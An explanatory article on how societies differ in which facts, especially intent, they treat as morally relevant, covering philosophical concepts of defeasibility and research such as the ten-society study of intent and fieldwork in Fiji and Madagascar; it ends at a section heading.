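# Cross-cultural disagreement about which facts are morally relevant

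## What is the difference between disagreeing about relevance and disagreeing about the verdict?

Societies can disagree about the verdict on an act, with one condemning what another allows, or about which facts are relevant to that verdict. Such facts might include whether the person meant the harm, whether the victim was a relative, who had agreed to what, and how old the people involved were. Two societies may condemn the same act and still disagree about which of these facts matter and how much. Psychologists study such disagreement with experiments, anthropologists by living among the people whose judgments they describe, and philosophers by asking what makes a fact relevant. The question now also matters to the makers of language models (AI systems trained on text that produce answers in words), because people ask these systems for moral advice, and good advice depends on first getting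 the right facts.

Suppose a man knocks over a trader's market stall and breaks her pots. Two onlookers, Ruth and Paul, agree that he did wrong, Ruth because she believes he did it to spite the trader, and Paul because the trader has lost a week's earnings. As long as nobody asks for their reasons, they seem to agree completely. Then a boy tells them that the man tripped on a loose stone. Ruth decides it was bad luck and takes her judgment back, but Paul still holds that the man wronged the trader and owes her the price of the pots, because they are just as broken. If the boy had instead told them that the pots were already cracked and about to be thrown away, Paul would have judged the man less harshly, while Ruth would still have condemned him for acting out of spite.

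At the start, Ruth and Paul share a verdict, which is an overall judgment of an act, such as that it was wrong, permissible, or deserving of punishment. They disagree about relevance. A fact is morally relevant if it changes the judgment, or should change it, when everything else about the case stays the same. The size of the change is the fact's weight. Ruth gives the loose stone a lot of weight, while Paul gives it none, meaning he treats it as irrelevant. An experiment can establish that hearing about the stone does not change Paul's judgment, but deciding whether it should requires moral argument.

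In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy describes the usual picture of how two people resolve a moral dispute. They sort out the facts, agree on which principles apply, and then agree on what those principles recommend. He points out that people can disagree about the principles without any practical effect on the case at hand, and can settle that disagreement later. Ruth and Paul were in that position until the boy spoke. A survey of verdicts can therefore overstate how far two societies agree, because its designers happened to choose cases in which different principles give the same verdict.

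### Judgments that end in "unless"

A defeater is a fact that cancels or reverses a judgment that would otherwise stand. For Ruth, the loose stone is a defeater. Lawyers and philosophers also distinguish justifications from excuses. A justification makes the act acceptable, for example if the man pushed the stall over to reach a child trapped behind it. An excuse leaves the act wrong but lessens the blame, for example if he was half mad with grief when he pushed it. People can agree that a fact matters and disagree about whether it justifies the act or excuses it. An excuse should change the answer to "How much blame does he deserve?" but not the answer to "Was it wrong?", so an investigator who asks only about wrongness will record a good excuse as an irrelevant fact.

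The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought defeaters into modern philosophy with his 1949 essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. Li (2020) sets out his argument in *The Influence of Linguistic Philosophy on Analytical Jurisprudence*. A law student who knows all the conditions for a valid contract still doesn't fully understand the concept. She must add an "unless" to her definition, followed by what can defeat the claim that a contract is valid even when all those conditions hold. A defendant can therefore answer a charge either by denying the facts or by accepting them all and adding another, such as that he killed in self-defence. Hart called such concepts "defeasible", a term from property law for an interest that remains intact unless one of several contingencies arises.

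Hart's example of a blow resembles the case of the pots. Smith hits someone, and people hold him responsible until they learn that the blow was an accident. Nobody disputes the witnesses' account of how his arm moved, but the judgment changes, and Hart concluded that this calls for a new judgment rather than a new description. He later disowned the essay in the preface to a 1968 book. Its most contentious claim was that to say someone performed an act is already to hold him responsible for it. *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Loui 1995) reports that readers have uniformly found the idea of defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay.

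Hart kept the "unless" and in 1961 applied it to moral rules. If you promise to visit a friend and then find that going would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill, you stay with the sick person. The rule about promises survives, even though nobody could list all its exceptions in advance. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, sees a difficulty in this. If the "unless" introduces a complete list, the exceptions could be listed after all. If it means only "unless there is reason not to", the rule is empty. He therefore reads it as "unless some other moral principle applies to the case and overturns the verdict of this one". For example, the principle that killing is wrong governs a killing unless a further fact, such as self-defence, brings in a more specific principle with the opposite verdict.

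Exceptions to moral rules make cultures harder to compare. Two societies may share the rule "killing is wrong" but differ on all the exceptions to it. Asking people whether they accept the rule will not reveal this difference. Researchers have to think of the exceptional cases and then ask people about them.

### Facts that act on other facts

A fact can also matter without counting for or against anything by itself. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguished several ways this happens, and Vorobej goes through his examples in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (2012). If a woman is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her, which Dancy calls a favourer. If I am the only other person around, that fact is an intensifier. It gives me no reason to do anything by itself, but it strengthens my reason to help her. If the trouble is all her own fault, that fact is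 an attenuator, which weakens my reason. An enabler is a condition that must hold for something to be a reason at all. My promise gives me a reason to act only if I am able to do what I promised and nobody forced me to promise, so both conditions are enablers. Duress is a disabler, because a forced promise gives me no reason to act.

A reason can be outweighed by other reasons or disabled, meaning that it does not count at all, and both can lead to the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. Usually, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, one may think that its humour still counts for something but is outweighed by the offence, or that humour of that sort counts for nothing. Either way, one concludes that the remark should not be made. The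 difference would appear only if someone varied how funny the remark was and checked whether the judgment changed.

Vorobej thinks the scheme has too many parts and that there are only two relations. A fact either supports a conclusion by itself, or has no bearing by itself but changes the support that another fact gives. Dancy writes that in the absence of the premise "I am able to do it", my promise would give me no reason to act. Vorobej objects that this is wrong if taken literally, because the promise still supports the conclusion when the premise is deleted from the argument. The support vanishes only if the premise is false. This difference between leaving a fact out and denying it matters for experiments, because nearly all readers will assume there was no duress in a story that doesn't mention it.

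According to Dancy's holism of reasons, a fact has no fixed weight. It may count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even count against, in another. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which usually makes an act better but does not when a sadist takes it in a victim's pain. He adds that the relevant factors in a case may not combine by simple addition. Even if holism is not entirely right, an experimenter always measures the weight of a fact in some particular story. If being the only person nearby makes no difference to people's judgements of a story where nobody needs help, that is not evidence that their society ignores this fact.

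### Measuring weight

Psychologists measure weight with vignettes, short invented stories that participants judge in versions that differ in one fact. In each society half the participants, picked at random, read that the man pushed the stall over on purpose. The other half read that he tripped. The rest of the story stays the same, and so does the question at the end. The gap between the two mean ratings is the weight of the fact in that society. With two societies there are four means, and one equation describes them:

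rating = b0 + b1·F + b2·Culture + b3·(F × Culture)

F is 1 in the version with the fact and 0 in the version without it. Culture is 0 for the baseline society and 1 for the other. The baseline society's mean rating without the fact is b0, and b1 is the weight of the fact there. The difference in verdict is b2, which is how much harsher or milder the other society is about the version without the fact. The difference in relevance is b3, which is how much the fact's weight in the other society differs from its weight in the baseline society. Statisticians call b3 an interaction effect because it measures how much the fact's effect depends on the society. Researchers compared judgments of intent in ten societies this way.

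In a hypothetical example, participants in three societies rate the severity of a harm from −2 (mildest) to +2 (harshest).

| Society | Intended harm | Accidental harm | Weight of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 |

Let F stand for intent and take A as the baseline, so that b0 is 0.2 and b1 is 1.6. For B, b2 is 1.5 and b3 is −1.5. A and B condemn intended harm equally, so someone who asked only about intended harm would report perfect agreement. But intent hardly counts in B, so the two societies disagree about its relevance. For C, b2 is −0.9 and b3 is 0. People in C judge intended and unintended harm less harshly than people in A, by the same amount in each case, and give intent the same weight. Their disagreement with A is only about the verdict.

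The value of b2 between A and B is 1.5, even though the two societies agree about intended harm, because b2 is the difference in verdict for the version in which F is 0, which here is the accident. If the analyst codes accidents as 1 and intended harms as 0, b2 drops to 0 and b3 becomes +1.5. If she codes the two versions as −½ and +½, b2 is 0.75, the difference averaged over both. The size of b3 is 1.5 under all three codings. When an interaction is large, no single number describes the difference in verdict, so the four means are a better guide.

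A yes-or-no question would give the wrong picture of which of these three societies agree about relevance. If each society were one person who held its mean rating and answered "bad" to anything above zero, A and B would call both harms bad, and C would call only the intended harm bad. A and B would look alike, and C would look like the exception.

The number b3 is also the hardest of the four to estimate precisely, because it is a difference between two differences and includes the sampling error of four means. Suppose fifty people read each version in each society and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a weight within one society is then 0.20, and that of b3 is 0.28. A b3 of −1.5 is far too large to be chance. But the b3 of zero between A and C is compatible with weights that differ by up to about 0.55 in either direction, a third of the weight itself,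 so a small study that finds no interaction has not shown that two societies agree about relevance.

### Asking people what matters

Researchers can ask people directly which considerations are relevant instead of inferring weights from ratings. The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, covers five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its thirty items are about relevance. In these items, participants rate how far each consideration is "relevant to your thinking" when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One fairness item reads "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the other half of the questionnaire, participants agree or disagree with moral statements.

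The 2023 revision of the questionnaire dropped the relevance section. Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the new version with data from 25 populations and describe it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They write that the relevance items had lowered the scales' internal consistency (how well items meant to measure the same thing correlate) and had confused some researchers, who used that half of the questionnaire without the other. The new items are all statements, which people rate from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". They measure what people value and how they react, and no longer measure what people consider relevant to a judgment.

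Researchers who want to measure what people say is relevant must therefore use the older questionnaire, whose scores are hard to compare between countries. Graham's team found that participants from Asia cared somewhat more about loyalty and purity than Western participants did, but everyone had answered in English on a Western academic website. Atari and colleagues cite a later study of a shortened form in 27 countries, which concluded that the scores could not be meaningfully compared, although another team found the short form's structure stable across societies.

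Even a perfect questionnaire of this type would not measure how much weight people give a fact. Its items name broad concerns, such as loyalty, rather than the facts of a particular case. People may also be poor judges of what moves them. Someone can sincerely say that intentions are extremely relevant and then rate the accident and the deliberate act the same. To learn how a society judges, I would trust the ratings over the declaration, though the declaration still shows which considerations people are prepared to defend.

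The remaining method is to tell people a story with few details and record what they ask. If Ruth and Paul heard only that a man broke a trader's pots, Ruth would ask whether he meant to, and Paul would ask what the pots were worth. This method spares the investigator from guessing the relevant facts beforehand, and she may learn of one she would never have thought to vary.

Sorting the answers is the difficult part. Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist whose stage theory long dominated research on moral development, scored the reasons people gave for their judgments against a scheme of six stages. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, report that when researchers used the scheme abroad, Buddhist monks in Ladakh scored lower than laypeople, and participants in India appealed to the unity of all life, a principle that Kohlberg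 had not discussed. John Snarey's review covered 27 cultural groups, and none of the eight traditional tribal or village societies showed the highest level of reasoning. Snarey attributed this to a bias in the model, which Kohlberg had developed largely with city people. A list for classifying people's questions could go wrong in the same way if its compilers knew only one society. People also do not ask about what they take for granted, so a participant who never asks whether the man acted intentionally may think intent is irrelevant, or may think it obvious that he did.

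### What can mislead

Society B's ratings of 1.8 and 1.7 are both close to the top of the scale, so the scale's limit may be hiding a larger difference between them. Suppose people in B would rate intended harm at 3.3 and accidental harm at 1.7 on a longer scale. Their weight for intent would be 1.6, as in A. A scale that stops at 2 would record 2.0 and 1.7, reducing the weight to 0.3. When Atari and colleagues built their questionnaire, they looked for items with such ceiling effects, or with floor effects, and considered removing them. An experimenter studying grave harms may not be able to drop the grave story, but she can add a milder one, such as a broken pot. If B rates the broken pot at 0.5 whether or not the harm was intended, a ceiling effect can't explain why intent makes no difference there.

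People may also use the same scale differently. If members of one society rate everything more harshly, the estimated weight doesn't change, because the extra harshness appears in both versions and cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. It does distort b2. If members of a society avoid the ends of the scale and spread their answers over half the range that people in A use, a weight of 1.6 becomes 0.8, and b3 reflects a difference in how people use the scale rather than a difference in relevance. Researchers can partly correct for this by varying two facts in each society and comparing their weights with each other.

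Translation can produce the same illusion. Researchers commonly have one person translate a text and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original. Atari and colleagues did this for Farsi, Spanish and Mandarin, and had bilingual researchers check the Spanish and Mandarin wording again. Some sentences are still hard to translate. In earlier work in Iran, Atari and two co-authors had trouble with an item about calling acts wrong on the grounds that they are "unnatural". In a vignette study, the wording of the question matters most. If "How wrong was it?" is translated as something closer to "How bad was what happened?", participants will rate the broken pots and ignore the stone, and intent will seem not to matter in a society where it matters a good deal.

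Participants also supply some facts themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a shift in moral psychology from the realistic dilemmas that Kohlberg used to less realistic, sharply focused scenarios that call for a quick reaction. A sparse story makes it easier to vary one fact at a time, but readers fill the gaps from their own experience, such as whether the man and the trader are related, whether she has a family to feed, and whether people who trip at markets tend to be drunk. The position from which they judge can also matter. In one study in Taiwan, participants' scores on Kohlberg's scheme changed depending on whether they reasoned about a dilemma as a son or as a father. If readers in two societies fill the gaps differently, they are judging different stories, and experimenters can find this out only by asking them afterwards what they assumed.

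Readers bring beliefs about how the world works to a story. Richard Shweder and colleagues found in 1987 that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The date of the death is decisive there but has no weight in most Western settings. But the judgment rests on ideas about the pollution that a death brings, which a Western reader of the same story is unlikely to share. Such beliefs are informational assumptions, and differences in them show up in b3 just as differences in relevance would.

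## Does it matter everywhere whether a harm was intended?

Until 2016, nearly all the experiments on how people judge accidents came from rich industrial countries, where "I didn't mean to" is usually a good excuse. Many psychologists thought people everywhere judged this way. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested the idea on 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, meaning communities of foragers, herders or small farmers who deal mostly with people they know. These were the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the villagers of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

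The idea that intent matters everywhere has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that in most moral judgments, especially those about harm, people everywhere consider why someone acted, so intent should carry about the same weight in every society. The weak version is that people in every society sometimes consider why someone acted, but how much weight they give it, and for which acts, may vary.

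### The stories and the ratings

Barrett and colleagues wrote two sets of stories. The first set describes four wrongs: a man takes someone else's bag, poisons a village's water, hits another person, or eats a food that his society disapproves of. Each wrong comes in four versions. In one he acts intentionally, and in another he acts by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own or by hitting the other person as he trips and falls. The other two versions leave out his intentions and give him either a reason to act or a reason not to. In the bag story, he has seen that the bag holds expensive things in one of these versions and nothing of value in the other.

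Every participant heard four stories, one in each version, and rated each on three five-point scales: how good or bad the act was, whether the man deserved reward or punishment, and whether other people would think well or badly of him. To check how participants had understood each story, the researchers also asked whether the man had acted on purpose, how the event affected the victim and how angry the victim would be.

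Acting by accident and having no motive reduced the severity of the ratings by similar amounts, so the researchers merged the four versions into two, "high intent" and "low intent". This makes the estimates more precise, but "low intent" may include deliberate acts as well as accidents, since a man who has no reason to take a bag may still have taken it on purpose.

Across all the societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher rating by about 5. If a listener had an even chance of calling the low-intent act bad or very bad, high intent would raise that chance to 83 per cent. The multiplier was 20 for theft, which would raise an even chance to 95 per cent, and 7 for poisoning, which would raise it to 88 per cent. For the forbidden food it was only 1.5, which would raise it to 60 per cent, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

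Intent affected judgments most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba. The Himba distinguished high from low intent in at least one of the four stories, but the Yasawans did so in none. In the stories of theft and poisoning, intent made a large difference in the two Western societies and little or none among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans, although participants overall considered these the two most harmful acts. This evidence contradicts the strong version of the idea that intent matters everywhere.

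### How much of the variation concerns intent?

The statistical model also estimates how much the ratings vary from one society, story or person to another. Each variance in the table is in log-odds, and a larger number means more variation.

| Source of variation | Variance | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 1.05 | How harshly societies judge overall |
| Story | 0.85 | How harshly people judge each of the four wrongs |
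| Participant | 0.81 | How harsh individuals are |
| Story × society | 0.64 | Which wrongs a society judges most harshly, whatever the intent |
| Intent × society | 0.26 | The weight of intent from society to society |
| Intent × story | 0.25 | The weight of intent from wrong to wrong |
| Question | 0.07 | Whether people answer more harshly about badness, punishment or reputation |

The first and fifth rows correspond to the two kinds of disagreement in the equation for vignette studies. Societies differ a good deal in their verdicts (a variance of 1.05) and less in the weight they give to intent (0.26), but the variation in weight still matters. Its standard deviation is 0.51, and the average effect of intent on the same scale is 1.62. High intent would multiply the odds by 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by more than 8 in a society one standard deviation above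 it. A society that gave intent no weight would be about three standard deviations below the average, which should be very rare. Two null results out of ten are therefore surprising, but ten societies are few for estimating a spread, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still be greater than zero.

Societies also differed more in the weight they gave intent for some wrongs than for others. When Barrett and colleagues analysed the stories separately, the differences between societies were largest for theft (an effect size of 1.54), much smaller for poisoning (0.50) and the blow (0.45), and absent for the forbidden food (0.00). The 322 participants each heard four stories, so in an average society only about sixteen people heard a given wrong with high intent and another sixteen with low intent. A null result for one story in one society is therefore weak evidence. The overall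 result for Yasawa is stronger because it draws on all four stories and 66 participants.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reconsiders the poisoning case from the earlier study, which Barrett co-wrote. The man puts insecticide in the water either knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a shared supply. They would then condemn the man for carelessness, and his believing it was safe would do little to reduce the blame. Their ratings would look like indifference to intent, even though the disagreement was about how much care people owe each other. The paper argues more broadly that context explains more than culture.

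### The forbidden food

Barrett and colleagues included a food story because earlier research suggested that intent matters less for acts that people find impure. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) traces much of the evidence to four experiments that Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe published in 2011. In those experiments, innocent intentions excused impure acts less than harmful ones. The multiplier of 1.5 seemed to confirm this difference across ten societies.

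At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The ethnographer at each site picked a food that local people disapproved of, and in Los Angeles it was dog meat. Participants there rated eating dog as roughly neutral, whether or not the man knew what he was eating. If an act isn't wrong, doing it on purpose can't make it worse. The Hadza were asked about snake and thought eating it was bad whether or not he knew, which fits the original idea better.

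Newer experiments are also evidence against a special rule for impurity. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that gave participants equally clear information about intent in disgusting and harmful cases. Under those conditions, intent mattered equally in both, even in Iran, where purity is a prominent moral concern. The low multiplier for food is thus poor evidence that people everywhere ignore intent when someone breaks a taboo. Daniel Fessler co-authored both this review and the ten-society study.

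### Five possible defences

In every story in the second set, one man hits another on purpose, but the circumstances differ. Each participant judged three of these stories, using the same scales.

In the self-defence story, a man hits someone who is attacking him. Participants in virtually every society judged the blow much less severely for this reason, often rating it neutral. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, they thought it praiseworthy.

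In the story about necessity, he hits someone who is blocking his way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire. Necessity reduced blame in almost as many places as self-defence did, and people in Storozhnitsa again praised him.

The societies disagreed about whether a mistake of fact excuses a harm. In the scenario, a man thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the two people are only playing. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa thought his mistake excused a great deal, while people in Yasawa thought it excused nothing.

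Societies were similarly split on insanity. People in the two Western societies treated the history of mental illness of the man in the story as a strong excuse, while people in some others, including Yasawa, did not treat it as an excuse at all.

The last man sincerely believes that it is good to hit a weak person to toughen him up, though his community disagrees. No society judged him less harshly than a man who struck someone without that belief. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people everywhere, or nearly everywhere, may think that some moral beliefs are mistaken. But the man presumably knows that his community rejects his view, and participants might have judged a stranger less harshly if he came from a place where everyone shared his belief.

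Ratings varied far more with the defence than with the society. The variance for the defence was 3.13, compared with 0.73 for differences between societies in how well each defence worked and 0.37 for differences in how harshly they judged overall. The odds of a harsher rating were 25 times as high in the other stories as in those about self-defence and necessity.

The main support for the weak version of the idea is that self-defence and necessity were widely accepted as defences, even by the Yasawans, who did not distinguish high from low intent in the first set. But the Yasawans may not have been thinking about the man's mind. Bystanders can see an attacker or a fire but not a mistaken belief, so a judge who looked only at the observable situation could accept both defences and reject the man's mistake, as the Yasawans did.

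### Did everyone judge the same story?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubted that the numbers from the ten societies were comparable at all. He complained that Barrett and colleagues used the word "moral" more than a hundred times without asking what, if anything, corresponded to it in each society. He also did not believe that "bad person", "on purpose" or "punishment" meant nearly the same thing everywhere. The Yasawans had rated every act in the first set equally mildly, and he suspected they thought they were supposed to keep pointing at the middle of the scale.

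He also found a fact in the ethnography that the experiment had left out. The theft in the story is between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. Earlier fieldwork had reported that they find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. If they see taking a stranger's bag as a minor matter, then taking it on purpose is not much worse than taking it by accident. This objection is serious because the weight of intent differed most between societies in the theft story.

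Clark Barrett replied in the comments, conceding that some, much or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. But he said the study was meant to measure variation, and the team had accepted less detail about each society in exchange for systematic data on many. Reviewers had repeatedly pressed for an explanation of the pattern. Barrett defended offering only brief speculations, because a made-up story would probably have been wrong and people would have kept associating it with the data. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked whether Barrett was contradicting himself by accepting that people may have interpreted the stories differently when the paper had announced that moral judgments themselves differ.

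Barrett answered that the ratings were at least moral ones. People may call a tuna fish bad without wanting to punish it, whereas in his data, ratings of badness, punishment and damage to reputation rose and fell together. An experienced ethnographer had run the study at each site and helped design and translate the stories. The team had also collected participants' explanations for later analysis.

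This answers the worry about the word "moral" fairly well. It doesn't address Scott-Phillips's point that people in different places may have imagined different events. The Yasawans' ratings in the second set are evidence against Sperber's guess, because people who always point to the middle of a scale would not have judged a man who fought off an attacker more mildly than one who struck without cause.

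Sperber would have preferred a different study, in which anthropologists in several societies used fieldwork and locally adapted experiments to answer the same few questions. Are there harms that people judge differently when they are accidental, and harms that they judge the same either way? Do people judge intentions that are never carried out? Nobody in the exchange reported having done such a study, but other researchers have investigated the last question in narrower ways.

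### Accidents and failed attempts

Asking whether it is worse to cause harm by accident or to try to poison a well and fail makes people weigh outcome against intent. McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, put this question to 151 indigenous Fijians from Yasawa, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 North Americans (Canadian students and American adults). They adapted the earlier stories and added new ones about breaking a social taboo and failing to cooperate.

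The Yasawans thought accidents slightly worse than failed attempts, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale of badness. The other groups thought failed attempts worse, the Indo-Fijians by 0.85 points and the North Americans by 0.50. Comparisons with intended harms, and with harmless acts done with good intentions, show separately how much the intention and the harm mattered.

| How much worse people rated… | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
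|---|---|---|---|
| Intended harm than accident (weight of intent) | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Failed attempt than harmless act (weight of intent) | 0.61 | 1.98 | 1.28 |
| Accident than harmless act (weight of outcome) | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| Intended harm than failed attempt (weight of outcome) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Intent does affect moral judgments in Yasawa, where the difference between how people judge intended and accidental harms is statistically significant. But the effect is less than half as large as in North America. The outcome affects Yasawans' judgments at least as much as North Americans', so a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale is unlikely to explain the smaller effect of intent.

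The comparison within Fiji also shows that a communal way of life is not enough by itself to make people discount intent. Indo-Fijians, like indigenous Fijians, depend heavily on their families and have a strong sense of hierarchy, yet they gave intent about twice as much weight as North Americans did. McNamara and colleagues attribute the Yasawan pattern to opacity of mind, a norm against claiming to know what others think or intend.

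The answers to a control question complicate this. When the researchers asked whether the man in the accident stories had acted on purpose or by accident, the Yasawans' average answer was in the middle of the scale, more than a point less "accidental" than in the other groups. McNamara and colleagues mention that people in Yasawa attribute some illnesses and deaths to sorcery, and may be reluctant to believe that accidents are really accidental. If so, some of the low weight they gave to intent comes from a difference in factual belief, since they may have condemned the man partly because they were not convinced that he was innocent. Indo-Fijians, by contrast, rated the effect of the accidents on the victim as slightly positive, so they may have been lenient partly because they imagined less harm.

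In a second experiment, McNamara and colleagues tried to change how much weight people gave to intent. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them, and said whether God could reward or punish them for these. For some stories, the Yasawans answered about ancestor spirits instead of God. When they had listed thoughts rather than actions, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and almost a full point more deserving of punishment, and they now wanted more punishment for a failed attempt than for an accident. The Canadians' judgments did not change significantly.

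McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans can use information about intent much as others do, but that it comes to mind less readily. The result is suggestive, but the reminder did more than direct attention to intent. It asked people to consider which thoughts God punishes, which could make a bad intention seem worse without making intentions in general more noticeable. Consistent with that reading, the reminder led Yasawans to count a bad intention against someone, but they did not judge accidents significantly more mildly, so the lack of a bad intention still did little to excuse a person.

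### A bad thought that nobody acts on

Unlike a failed attempt, a bad thought involves no outward action. In *Religion and the Morality of Mentality* (2001), Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin asked American students about people who merely had bad thoughts, such as a man who dislikes his parents or a student who thinks about harming a professor's dog. In the best-known story, the recently married Mr. B. consciously entertains thoughts of an affair with an attractive colleague. Protestant students judged such people more harshly than Jewish students did, though both groups condemned immoral behaviour.

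Cohen and Rozin had expected this from the two religions' teachings. Protestants emphasise faith and the condition of the soul, and Jesus says in the Gospel of Matthew that a man who looks at a woman lustfully has already committed adultery in his heart. Judaism emphasises conduct more, and accepts that everyone has both good and evil inclinations. A person may even deserve credit for resisting an evil one.

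The four original studies were small, with 98 to 196 students each. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, repeated the study of Mr. B. with 833 people in five countries, after registering their methods and planned analyses. The gap between American Jews and Protestants was 0.66 standard deviations, almost the same as the original 0.71. It remained when they compared only these two groups and controlled for sex, education and religiosity, but not when they added Catholics and nonreligious Americans.

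Some of the disagreement is about moral relevance itself. Participants rated the statement "Immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). American Protestants averaged 3.16 and American Jews 1.90. When Wormley and colleagues took these answers into account, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their view of Mr. B. This explains little, however, because the statement is so close to the judgment about Mr. B. Factual beliefs also play a part. Cohen and Rozin found that the gap narrowed somewhat when they allowed for beliefs about whether people can control their thoughts and whether thoughts tend to lead to actions.

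Agreement also varied by country among people with the same religion, or with none. Israeli Jews agreed with the statement more than American Jews did (2.63), and Brazilian Protestants more than American Protestants (4.07). Nonreligious people in China averaged 2.75, compared with 1.90 for nonreligious Americans, while Irish and American Catholics were almost identical. Collectivism was also associated with agreement, although Cohen had earlier suggested that moralising about thoughts was an individualistic tendency. Judgments of Mr. B. are harder to compare between countries because answers to the five questions about him were not related to each other in the same way in every group.

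## Do some societies disregard motives, or only in certain situations?

Long before psychologists tested the role of intent with vignettes, anthropologists described societies that seemed to disregard it. Many of their reports come from the Pacific, where people often say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Robbins and Rumsey discuss this idea as the "opacity of other minds" in *Introduction* (2008), the opening essay of a collection in *Anthropological Quarterly*. McNamara and colleagues used this norm to explain the Yasawans' judgments of accidents.

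The norm affects everyday talk. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues report in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (2020) that people in some of these societies may punish anyone who gossips about other people's intentions. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, when a child says that someone is sad, adults correct her by saying that the person is crying.

But people can say that minds are unknowable and still care about what is in them. In *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'*, Rumsey (2013) studied speakers of Ku Waru in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. In transcripts of their legal disputes, they almost never attributed a specific thought to another person, and they argued that only God could know why someone had committed an offence. At home, parents and young children mentioned particular beliefs and desires much less often than North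 American families did, but they talked more about lying and deceit. Rumsey concluded that Ku Waru speakers say minds are unknowable to warn each other against trusting what people say about their own motives. Barrett and Saxe infer that people with such a norm may be especially vigilant about other minds.

This kind of distrust can lead people to give intent less weight in practice, even where they think it is relevant. Suppose Ruth, who took back her judgment when she heard that the man had tripped, lived in a town where everyone who knocks over a stall claims to have tripped. She would still think that spite made the act worse, but she would stop accepting the excuse. In an experiment, her answers would look like Paul's.

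The Korowai of West Papua have other reasons for saying that minds are opaque. According to *Think Twice*, a study of their language, they are expressing a fear of how unpredictable other people can be and a wish to respect everyone's freedom to act.

The norm may still affect how people think. In an experiment that Curtin and colleagues cite, indigenous Fijians were less likely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans to use a person's mistaken belief to predict what that person would do. The indigenous Fijians also reported thinking less about other people's minds.

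### Disasters that follow innocent acts

In Madagascar, the same people seem to disregard intent in one setting and rely on it in another. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork with three peoples of the island. People there expect incest to bring disaster on a whole community, with crops failing, canoes overturning at sea and children dying, whether or not the couple knew they were related. If the family connection goes back three or four generations, the couple may learn of it only when misfortune strikes. Many innocent people must then help with the expensive and dangerous rituals that put things right.

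Intent matters a great deal when the harm is ordinary. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket must replace it whether or not she meant to break it. She apologises and offers a new one if she stumbled over it, but if she kicked it, a fight breaks out and the village assembly may make her pay extra. Ancestral taboos, such as a family's ban on eating pork, fall somewhere in between. Astuti and Bloch describe a study in which fifteen adults heard about a baby found in the forest and raised by strangers who know nothing about his parents. Twelve said that his father's food taboo would not affect him, because he did not know about it. The other three expected him to fall ill or go mad if he ate the forbidden food.

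People consider intent even when they judge incest. Astuti and Bloch told a story about a brother and sister who grow up apart, meet as adults and sleep together without knowing they are related. Listeners said that the two were not at fault but that their families would still suffer. Astuti and Bloch think people set intent aside when they think about the disaster that follows, because incest threatens the whole kinship system their social life depends on.

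Malagasy beliefs about incest may not show any disregard for intent. Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, point out that a belief about what incest causes is not a moral judgment. Saying that a bullet can kill someone even if the shooter was aiming at a bottle does not show indifference to intent. The Malagasy verb for committing incest literally means "to cause a calamity", which suggests that people regard the disaster as a natural consequence rather than a punishment. Helping with the rituals may then be more like helping after a hurricane than like being punished for a crime. Astuti and Bloch also do not report whether a couple who knew they were related would have to contribute more than a couple who did not. These objections are convincing, because the belief about disaster is an informational assumption and the clearest moral judgment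 in the fieldwork is that ignorance excuses the couple.

### Lies told by mistake

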